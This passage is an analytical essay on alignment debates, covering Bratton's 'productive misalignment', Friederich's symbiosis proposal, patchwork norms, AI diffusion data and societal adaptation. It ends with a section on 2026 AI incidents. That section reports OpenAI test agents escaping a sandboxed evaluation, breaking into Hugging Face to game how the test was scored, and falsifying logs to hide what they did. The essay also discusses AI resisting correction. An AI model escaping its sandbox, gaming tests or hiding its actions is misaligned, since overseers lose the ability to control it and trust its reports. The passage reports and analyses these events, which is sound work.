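In his July 2024 lecture, Bratton drew a grid of more or less alignment against good or bad results. People are used to thinking that more alignment brings good results and less brings bad ones. He wanted to explore the case where less alignment brings good results, which he called a starting point rather than a conclusion. He went further, saying that protecting the overhang was an equally important part of AI ethics. This comes close to the claim that people should deliberately leave a gap open.

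His examples don't support such a strong claim, because the useful surprises came from systems that were doing what their developers wanted. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win at Go, and it played Move 37 to win. The move broke with human convention but didn't violate anyone's instructions. It was also played on a board of 361 points, where the worst possible outcome was a lost game.

One of the studio's own projects unintentionally illustrates the same point. Antikythera's article describes the worry that image generators settle into a "Canny Valley", where every picture looks like what the user already expected. The researchers propose aiming for an "Uncanny Ridge" between the predictable and the unrecognisable. Because what counts as new depends on the person, they would measure novelty against each user's expectations and include it in the loss function, the quantity that training is designed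 to reduce. A system trained this way would surprise people by the right amount because they had asked it to, which is ordinary alignment with an unusual target.

Loss of control is different from a useful mismatch between AI and society, but Bratton sometimes conflates the two. Near the end of his 2025 talk he says that humans are "blessed to never truly understand or control" the evolution they set in motion. Nobody controls the long-term effects of a major technology, as Collingridge's example of the car shows. But people who can't predict the effects of cars can still build roads, set speed limits and take away a drunk driver's keys. An AI that resisted correction would remove even that kind of control.

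The best reply is that AI could still produce the surprises Bratton values if people let it explore hypotheses, proofs and designs freely but kept firm control over what it does in the world, such as spending money or running a laboratory. This would preserve most of what he values about the telescope. It wouldn't fully satisfy his later work, in which he hopes for AI that evolves in the open.

### Diffusionism

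By 2026 Bratton had shifted his emphasis from protecting a gap to closing one. Antikythera's *The Singularity will not be Singular + The Stack Decade* (2026) describes a lecture he gave in San Francisco on 14 March. It refers to an "alignment gap" that widens every day because AI capability grows exponentially while social change remains linear, though Bratton gives no measurement of either. The description does not use the terms "civilizational overhang" or "productive misalignment".

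His remedy is diffusionism, the belief that spreading general machine intelligence widely and cheaply will do far more good than harm, despite much disruption. He wants AI to be open and decentralised so that users and communities can discover suitable norms "one context at a time", instead of receiving a single set of values from a company or a state. The venture announcement adds that legislation and guidelines can't produce alignment by themselves. It proposes "green lines" to complement the red lines that others want to draw. These are the conditions that would make the most possibilities available to the most people.

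The announcement also gives more weight to the consequences of failure than Bratton's earlier work did. If society and AI don't adapt to each other successfully, the likely results, according to the announcement, are needless harm, lost benefits and financial instability for AI providers. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier wish to protect the overhang. The two positions are compatible if people close the application overhang, by learning to use what AI can do, while leaving room for the epistemic one. Bratton drew that distinction in 2023 but blurred it in 2024, when he described the overhang worth protecting as things AI can do that society has yet to absorb.

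Bratton wants AI to refuse to make chemical weapons, but diffusionism makes this safety exception hard to enforce. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with modest skill can retrain it to stop refusing, and the company can't recall the copies. A diffusionist can answer that developers should publish models openly up to some level of danger and restrict access above it. That is sensible, but somebody would have to test the models and set the level, which would bring back much of the central authority that diffusionists hoped to avoid.

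Cheap access may not spread power very far either. Antikythera describes AI as a means of production that anyone can have for a monthly subscription, and expects this to weaken established institutions. But subscribers don't own the models they use, and when Anthropic disabled its two most capable models in 2026, every customer lost access within hours. Open models would solve this problem, but it would be impossible to recall them.

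There are also harms that no user can fix alone. A factory worker in 1890 could be careful around a dangerous machine, but only a legislature could make every employer insure against injuries. Bottom-up experiments are a poor substitute for passing such a law, but they help legislators decide what it should contain by showing which effects are real. Collingridge thought that ignorance of effects was half the difficulty.

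### Who decides which norms give way

"Culture must adapt" doesn't specify whose habits have to change or who has the authority to say so. Bratton's discussion of a 2024 dispute shows why this matters. Many people accused OpenAI of copying the actress Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT. In his July lecture, Bratton says that the voice belonged to another performer, who had recorded it before the company approached Johansson. He suggests that culture is like a river from which individuality briefly emerges, and has never consisted of individually owned pieces of property. On this account, language models represent the river.

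Even if he is right about how culture works, it doesn't follow that a company may use a performer's recordings without paying. Describing how a model stores a voice doesn't settle who should profit from it, because that is a question about fairness. The norm under pressure protects performers, and AI companies would gain if it were abandoned.

Cybernetic Forests' *Is the Media Studies Cabal in the Room With Us Right Now?* argues more broadly that philosophy of technology is of limited use when it loses touch with a technology's material effects. Bratton writes about chips, energy and trade, but when he discusses which norms should give way, he seldom mentions the people who would be harmed.

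His best reply is that facts can remove the reasons for a norm even though they can't determine what should replace it. If a town banned night-time swimming because everyone believed moonlight caused fever, evidence that it didn't would remove the justification for the ban. The townspeople might still keep it because people drown in the dark. What AI reveals can likewise reopen a question, which people then have to settle through some legitimate process. The Hollywood agreements are a decent model, because the people whose work was at stake took part in the negotiations and could refuse to sign.

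Norms that emerge from millions of separate uses have no such table. Antikythera's *Cognitive Infrastructures* (2024), a page the programme has kept adding to, announces a July 2026 talk in which Bratton imagines 8 billion human minds alongside a trillion human-level AI minds, or 125 for every person. If norms arise from interaction and most interactions involve AI, whoever trains the AI will have most of the influence over the norms, though nobody will have voted for that.

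### Friederich's case against obedient AI

The philosopher Simon Friederich shares this concern about power, and it leads him to question alignment for quite different reasons from Bratton, who thinks human values are too narrow a guide for AI. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies in the transition to artificial general intelligence*, Friederich (2023) worries about the particular humans who would give AI its orders.

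Friederich considers AGI that is intent-aligned, meaning it always tries to do what its operators want. Such a system would give its operators enormous power. He thinks someone would almost certainly exploit that power catastrophically sooner or later, perhaps ending in human extinction or a permanent dystopia. He therefore suggests that liberal democracies, if they allow AGI at all, might let it develop as a social project over several generations. The resulting AGI would live in symbiosis with people rather than simply obey its operators.

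Failed coups show why obedience might be dangerous. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom may refuse. A ruler with perfectly obedient machines would need far fewer such people.

Whether catastrophic misuse is almost certain to happen "sooner or later" depends on how the annual risk changes over time. If, to use invented numbers, the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance that it happens at least once is about 63% over a century and about 95% over three centuries. But if institutions learn to manage the danger and the annual risk halves every decade, the total never rises above about 18%. An 18% chance of permanent dystopia is still appalling, but it is far from near certainty, and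 it is a reason to improve the controls on operators as well as a reason to abandon obedient AI.

The obvious danger in Friederich's alternative is that AI which doesn't obey people may not stay symbiotic with them. Symbiosis in nature can fail when conditions change, as it does for corals, which get most of their food from algae living in their tissue. When the sea grows too warm, they lose the algae and often starve. A partnership between people and AI might last while AI needed people to build its chips and run its power stations. Once machines could do that work, people would have little to bargain with and would have to rely on AI's goodwill. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a related fear about human influence in general. By contrast, a person who abuses an obedient AI will at least grow old, and may lose power through an election or a war.

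Friederich's defenders can reply that an AI can be independent of its operators without being independent of everyone. A judge doesn't take orders from the justice minister, but has to follow the law, give reasons and accept appeals. An AI might similarly refuse an unlawful order from the company or president in charge of it while remaining open to correction through courts and legislatures. This seems to me the most promising form of the idea. It is also a kind of alignment, to a constitution rather than an operator, and if the developers intended the refusals, the AI wouldn't be technically misaligned.

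Friederich discusses whether to build intent-aligned AGI first, as an intermediate step. People could correct an obedient system while they worked out what a good partnership would require, but whoever controlled the system would have strong reasons to postpone the move to partnership.

### A patchwork of norms

A constitution for AI assumes that people can agree on its contents. Leibo, Vezhnevets, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) doubt that people will agree on much. The title of their paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, draws on the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly.

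They reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would agree on one ethics. If disagreement is permanent, a single set of values for every AI system will offend many of the people who live with it, and may provoke resistance and weaken trust in institutions. They propose four design principles: sensitivity to context, customisation by communities, continual adaptation, and governance by many overlapping authorities.

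On this view, an AI fails when it behaves inappropriately for its setting. A chatbot that describes a murder in gory detail may be appropriate in a horror game but not in a primary school, so no universal rule about gore works for both. The view also makes concrete Bratton's hope that people will work out norms one context at a time, but it does not require his assumption that AI has deep truths to teach them.

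A patchwork of norms limits the damage when one of them turns out badly. If one school district lets pupils use AI in exams and regrets it, its neighbours can learn from the mistake. With one rule for everybody, every district would make the same mistake, and there would be no district with a different rule to compare them with.

But a productive misfit is hard to recognise by a standard of appropriateness. In February 1960 four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked for service. They were deliberately violating the counter's norms. An AI adviser that had learned those norms perfectly would have told them to leave. If failure means breaking the norms of a setting, then an AI that exposes an unjust norm has failed, and so have the people it helps.

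The reply is that settings overlap. The lunch counter was also in a country with a constitution and a national press, and the students' conduct was entirely appropriate by some of that country's standards. When many authorities govern, people who lose under one can appeal to another. This is a good answer when the wider authority is better than the local one, but the four principles can't guarantee that it will be.

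Some dangers also cross every boundary. A community that lets its AI help design pathogens endangers people who never accepted its norms, so a patchwork of local norms needs a few rules that apply everywhere. People can sometimes agree on such rules without sharing an ethics. A Catholic and a utilitarian, for example, can both support a ban on engineered smallpox for their own reasons.

### Preparing institutions first

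Reverse alignment is RadicalxChange's idea that a technology's promised gains appear only once the organisations around it adapt. It involves changing firms, agencies and schools so that they can use AI well, whereas ordinary alignment changes the AI to suit society. It requires accepting less philosophy than Bratton's argument does, because a hospital can reorganise its records for an AI system without believing that the system will transform human self-understanding.

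It is as much a rival to productive misalignment as a version of it. If institutions can prepare, they don't need a painful mismatch to make them change. The Clay Mathematics Institute could have written rules for computer-checked proofs before 2026, since mathematicians had used such proofs for years. A defender of the necessity claim would say it didn't, and that institutions rarely rewrite rules until they face a case the old ones can't handle. Perez made a similar argument about crashes, with mixed success.

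Adapting institutions to a technology can also mean adapting people to the interests of those who sell it. Before the 1920s, American pedestrians, including children, used city streets more or less as they liked. As cars killed more and more of them, some cities considered strict speed limits. Motoring organisations campaigned instead for rules that confined pedestrians to the pavement and crossings, and helped to popularise the insult "jaywalker" for anyone who walked elsewhere. Institutions adapted to the car in this way, and pedestrians lost most of the street. The historian Peter Norton tells this story in *Fighting Traffic* (2008).

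The best answer is to prepare institutions to restrain harmful AI capabilities as well as to use AI. A school that is ready for AI, for example, has a way to teach essay-writing and a way to forbid AI in some examinations. The people affected need a say in which uses are allowed, which the pedestrians mostly did not have.

As Collingridge argued, nobody can prepare for an effect that nobody has foreseen, but some preparations are useful whatever happens. An agency can hire people who understand the models, secure the right to inspect them, and write rules that expire unless renewed. South Korea's law on emergency testing was a preparation of this general kind, and it worked even though the people who wrote it didn't know which virus would come next.

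## How fast society absorbs AI: the dispute of 2024 to 2026

Preparations like South Korea's take years, so they help only if institutions have that long. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that they do. The essay, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, even if the models improve quickly. "Normal" means comparable to electricity or the internet, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect very large effects. They think people can keep AI under control as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

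### Speed limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into invention, which produces new methods; innovation, which turns them into products; and diffusion, which spreads the products through an economy. Diffusion starts with individuals learning to use a product and continues as organisations and laws adapt to it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example, a type of measurement and some obstacles for each stage, roughly as follows.

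| Stage | Example | Usual measurement | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same methods |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps | Products must be reliable, and some improve only through use |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
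| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A benchmark score may therefore be weak evidence about the later stages. For example, a model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn on real roads, where developers could let them drive more only as they became safer. Even a technology with obvious benefits can stall for reasons that engineers can't fix. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

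They conclude that people have many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects, because benefits and harms arise when somebody uses AI. Most of the obstacles lie outside the model, so a better model does not remove them. On this view, neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's estimate of how soon AI will transform the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption depends on separating access from use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year before 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it is used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity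 by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes an hour of assisted work about 25% more productive.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses the same two-month record as evidence that people are adopting AI faster than most earlier technologies. Both readings can be right, because people tried chatbots unusually quickly but most had not yet reorganised their work around them.

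A better objection is that AI could help remove the obstacles. An AI system might redesign the factory around it, which an electric motor could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the possibility of future systems that learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. Past rates of diffusion would then be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that no system can grant itself a licence or finish a year-long clinical trial in a week. That answer works better for hospitals than for software firms, which need nobody's permission to replace a tool.

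The 2025 guide concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, though it says researchers are nowhere close to that. By July 2026, Narayanan was telling a machine-learning conference to take the possibility seriously (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

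Yascha Mounk raises a different doubt in Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He says that a change on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal, even if it takes decades. People could have plenty of time and still end up somewhere they did not want to be.

### Losing influence without a sudden jump

Kulveit and colleagues describe how that might happen. They start by asking why institutions serve people at all. Their argument does not depend on fast adoption, so they could accept nearly every number in Narayanan's slides.

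People control institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. Institutions also depend on people as workers, as customers with wages to spend, and as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence matters, because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so the economy is mainly people making things for other people. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer pay for most consumption, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

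This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. A company can copy an AI system cheaply but has to train each new employee for years. It also has to pay payroll taxes and follow workplace safety rules for its employees, while few equivalent requirements apply to AI.

People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, a loss that a survey of current AI use would not measure. Suppose a law firm stops hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work within five years. It may use very little AI in the meantime, but in fifteen years it will have few senior lawyers who can tell whether the AI's work is any good.

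In a milder outcome, people stay comfortable, perhaps by owning shares or receiving a universal income, but lose their say over what the economy produces. Growth and rising incomes could hide this loss. In a worse outcome, AI firms outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities in a country that is rich by standard economic measures. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice and still fail to stop the process, because companies that profit from it can spend some of the money on influencing politics and culture.

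The two sides disagree mainly about whether people keep their bargaining power during a slow transition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI, so people stay necessary and use the extra time to correct mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode those jobs too. If they are right, people who wait for clear evidence of harm may have less power to respond when that evidence arrives.

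Pensioners are a problem for the pessimistic view because they show that people can lose economic usefulness without losing political influence. They do little paid work, yet many democracies protect their incomes carefully, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that their votes count because human officials carry out the result of an election. A society in which nearly everyone was economically unnecessary would have neither safeguard. This reply is plausible, but it makes the danger depend on AI replacing officials, police and soldiers as well as office workers, which would take much longer and be harder to overlook.

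Their argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI stalled when it could help most workers but replace few of them, firms and governments would still need people.

Labour's share of national income offers a partial test. It should fall a lot if AI replaces workers and stay fairly steady if people move into supervising AI. But some measures of the American share had already fallen by several percentage points before recent AI existed, so a small fall would prove little. A steady share would also be inconclusive, because companies could keep paying supervisors who approve whatever the AI produces.

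### How fast capability and use are growing

METR, an American research group that evaluates AI, measures capability by time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This doesn't mean that the system can work unsupervised for two hours.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Extending the trend for a year multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 at the slower rate and by about 17 at the faster one.

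METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, it had estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Most of the tasks come from software and similar technical work, where a program can often check the answer. Few employers would hand a job to a system that failed half the time, so the 50% horizon is a poor guide to what firms can delegate.

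The US Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms used to ask whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes grew from under 4% in autumn 2023 to around 10% two years later. Late in 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share rose to about 18%. Much of that increase came from the new wording, so a chart joining the two series would misleadingly show AI use nearly doubling within a few months.

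The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the new question alone. If that growth rate continued, the share would double in a little over two years.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which covers November 2025 to January 2026, also finds that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function. Those firms accounted for 32% of employment because large companies use AI more. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60% used AI. Most adopters (57%) used it in three functions or fewer. In 23% of firms, workers used AI for some of their tasks, sometimes when the firm itself had not adopted it, so a manager who reports no AI use may be wrong.

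### Where the extra code went

Software is the best place to look for fast absorption, since the tools are good and programmers like trying them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a colleague has reviewed and accepted. It paid for AI tools without limits on use, so He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound rather than typical of the industry.

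Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so the researchers compared each developer's output with their own earlier output. They then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Under the strictest controls for the calendar month, the gain attributable to AI was about 50%. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

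The gain was larger in projects started since 2022 and barely present in old ones, which recalls the old factories that slowed electrification.

Review became the bottleneck. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and each reviewer handled about twice as many as before. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time controlling AI, but at this company the workload grew faster than the attention people could give it. Developers did not undo or repair changes more often than before, so the thinner review had done no visible damage by April 2026. But a design mistake can take years to become expensive, and the study ends ten months after the announcement.

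In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code led to more released software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and finished releases by 30%.

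Most of the extra work had not become extra software. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared from the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The data cannot show whether many of the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might be larger.

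Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.2 that Allen used for capital and labour in 1810. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this implies:

*Y* = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Here *X* is the amount of code, *H* is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and *Y* is finished software. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is 1. If human work stays the same, doubling the code raises *Y* by about 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, which is roughly the limit however much code is added.

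The ceiling rises if AI also takes over the later stages, as automated review began to do at the company He and colleagues studied. A bottleneck can protect people's influence for a while, because nothing ships without them, but it also gives the firm a strong reason to remove them from that stage.

### Why these figures do not give one gap

Subtracting the growth of adoption from the growth of capability doesn't give the size of the civilizational overhang, because the available measures use different units. METR measures hours of human work, the Census Bureau counts firms, and the two software studies count pieces of code. Converting everything to an index makes the subtraction possible but not meaningful.

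Suppose that over eight months the time horizon quadruples while the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 22%. If both are indexed to 100 at the start, they end at 400 and 122, a gap of 278. In doublings, the time horizon has risen by 2 and adoption by 0.3, a gap of 1.7. Neither gap measures a burden on anyone. The index gap also has to widen eventually, because the time horizon can keep doubling while a share that starts at 22% can double only twice before it nears 100%, so even a society that absorbed AI perfectly would appear to fall further behind.

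A better measure would count AI capability and its use in the same unit. In a hypothetical hospital that sends 100 letters to patients' doctors, AI could draft 70 to an acceptable standard but drafts only 30, and a clinician properly checks 20 of those. The unused capability is then 40 letters, and 10 AI-drafted letters go out without a proper check. These figures are meaningful for the hospital, but nobody could add them to a court's backlog or a school's trouble with essays.

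Low use, even when measured well, can have different causes. Sometimes people are not ready. Use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose between models automatically, so many ChatGPT users had probably never considered the better model. In other cases the product may be worth little, which is one explanation for the new apps that hardly anyone used.

People may also be sensibly cautious. In American Medical Association surveys, about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Doctors are liable for malpractice and must follow professional codes. Some may have been too slow to try a useful check, but others may have been right that the chatbots of 2024 were not yet good enough.

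One way to tell these cases apart is to remove a single obstacle and see what changes. The company in the study by He and colleagues removed the cost of the tools, but its old projects still gained little. Cost was therefore probably not their main obstacle. Without such a test, a government that subsidises AI use may not know whether it is helping people who lack access or pushing people to adopt AI despite reasonable doubts. Narayanan's slides recommend promoting diffusion but also warn governments against hasty adoption.

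Average adoption is an even poorer guide to harms that a few users can cause. If 78% of firms don't use AI, a criminal gang can still use it against them.

### Adapting to a capability that has already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from this kind of danger. Most plans for managing advanced AI try to change which capabilities exist or who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. That becomes harder as AI gets cheaper to build. The computing power used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 at least 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Some developers also release models without safeguards.

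Societal adaptation means reducing the harm from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion. The paper compares it to building flood defences, which complement cuts in carbon emissions. It describes a chain that runs from development and diffusion to use, initial harm and wider impact, and looks for ways to intervene at the last three stages. A society can *avoid* the harmful use by making it harder or more costly, *defend* against it so that the attempt fails, or *remedy* the damage afterwards.

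Spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to one person, shows how these measures work together. A company can avoid some attacks by keeping its staff's contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones reduce the value of what he steals. The paper applies the same approach to larger risks.

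| Risk | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made election propaganda | Criminalise interference | Warn the public and label where content came from | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote |
| AI-assisted attacks on power or water systems | Detect intruders and agree to prosecute across borders | Share information and use AI to strengthen security | Keep backups, repair quickly and compensate victims |
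| Important decisions made by AI without effective oversight | Regulate automation where the stakes are high | Require human involvement, audits and protection for whistleblowers | Remove the AI from its role and share reports of the incident |

The effects of these measures multiply. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $100,000, for a total of $5 million. Halving the attempts, the success rate and the damage per success cuts the total to $625,000, an eighth of the original. But if AI then lets criminals double their attempts every year, the total returns to $5 million after three years.

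That is why Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle, and resilience as a society's ability to keep that cycle going. People identify and assess a risk, develop a response, put it into practice and then start again as capabilities and uses change. The length of the cycle is critical, because losses can grow even when every round of defence works. If criminals double their attempts each year and a company halves its average loss per attempt every two years, its total losses grow by about 40% a year.

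Another weakness of adaptation is that its costs often fall on people who didn't create the danger. A small firm, for example, pays for anti-phishing training while the model's developer keeps the revenue. Remedies also work only if someone survives to receive them and the damage can be undone. They help after a password is stolen but are nearly useless after an engineered pandemic, so the most dangerous capabilities still call for limits at the source.

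A law that requires a human to approve each AI decision doesn't guarantee that the human pays attention. In the study by He and colleagues, reviewers stayed in the process but increasingly approved code without comment. An effective law would have to limit the number of decisions per reviewer or test reviewers by inserting known errors, and either would slow the work down.

### Using AI to speed up institutions

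If the cycle has to run faster, AI could help. Agencies could use it to search incident reports for patterns, draft rules and look for loopholes before a rule takes effect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even unreliable AI is very helpful for finding errors. A false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time, while a real error the AI finds may be one that everyone else missed.

AI may also help people to agree. In a 2024 Google DeepMind experiment known as the Habermas Machine, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had a language model read the opinions of small groups in Britain and draft statements that the members might endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. No law or budget depended on the result, though, and people may find it easier to accept a well-worded compromise when it has no practical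 consequences for them.

The most urgent reason to develop such tools is the compressed century described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years while people think and organise at their usual speed. At that rate, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. Governments would have had about two and a half years, instead of almost 25, between the bombing of Hiroshima and the entry into force of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

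MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think people can leave every problem to the better AI that such a decade would produce. Some decisions, such as who controls the most capable systems, might come before that AI is ready. They therefore want AI that improves human judgement to arrive before the capabilities that strain it most.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a century's worth of inventions would not change everyday life by as much as a century does, because the inventions would still have to get through the later stages of diffusion. This is a good reason to doubt that hospitals or building sites would change ten times faster. It is less reassuring about weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks, because a few well-funded users could start using these without waiting for the rest of the economy.

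There are also limits to how much AI can speed up an institution. The bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues found in software probably exists in government too, where drafting bills faster does little if they then wait months for a committee. Opponents can use the same tools, so a regulator that reads ten times as many submissions gains nothing if lobbyists send ten times as many. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such arms races in law and scientific research, where competition absorbs much of the gain before it benefits anyone else.

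Using AI to govern AI can also bring about what Kulveit and colleagues fear. An agency that relies on AI to analyse evidence and recommend decisions may respond much faster, but after a few years its staff may no longer be able to do the work themselves or recognise a bad recommendation. The agency could reduce this danger by having people decide a random sample of cases without AI and comparing their decisions with the AI's recommendations. These checks would take time, so an agency in a hurry would be tempted to skip them.

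Some delay in public life also has a purpose. A ministry might use AI to draft a rule for care homes in an afternoon and sort ten thousand comments on it overnight. Residents, their families and staff would still need several weeks to hear about the rule, talk it over and decide what to say.

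## What institutions did after the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools, broke into computers that their developers had never meant them to access. Governments and companies could then respond to actual events instead of forecasts. Their responses test the weak claim that a gap between AI and institutions can sometimes prompt reform.

According to the warning-shot argument, institutions will respond well to a limited accident because it convinces people who ignored reports and open letters, and politicians can then act with voters' support before anything worse happens. The objection is that people may instead fix one fault, dismiss one official and feel safer than they are.

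A response supports the argument fully only if it meets four criteria:

- *Cause:* the institution acted because of the incident and would not have done much the same thing anyway.
- *Fit:* the response deals with what went wrong.
- *Force:* somebody has to comply and pays a price for refusing.
- *Duration:* the change outlasts the news coverage.

Whether the incidents caused the institutions' responses is the hardest thing to establish. If a bill had a 60% chance of passing before an accident and an 80% chance afterwards, to use invented numbers, three out of every four such bills that pass would have passed anyway. How long the responses will last is also hard to judge, because by 4 December 2026 less than five months had gone by since the main incident.

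### The Hugging Face breach and the Medicare portal

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Nearly 700 of them took part and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

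OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the agents got out through flaws in OpenAI's own systems and went to Hugging Face for data that might help them with the test. They reached a limited set of data and several accounts. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour afterwards, concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

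This was technical misalignment, since OpenAI wanted an honest measurement and its agents carried out a break-in instead. It was also a failure of oversight, because the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI took a week after it ended to recognise the agents as its own.

The Australian government was late to disclose another intrusion. It said only after the Hugging Face case that an OpenAI agent had breached the health data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face had told its users about its own intrusion within days. Until patients are told about an intrusion, they can't respond by changing their passwords or watching for fraud.

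OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This may be the year's best evidence for the warning-shot argument, because noticing one incident led to a search that found many others. Because of that search, reported incidents would have risen after July even if the agents had behaved no worse than before.

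The order of events matters for judging what the breach caused.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's new safety policy drops its pledge to pause |
| Mid-May | Trump and Xi agree to start talks on AI |
| June | Trump orders voluntary government scrutiny of new models; the government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face |
| 27 July | The EU's delay to its high-risk duties takes effect |
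| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to host outside evaluators |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI model gets onto the internet, and the company pauses again |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories set their first deadlines |

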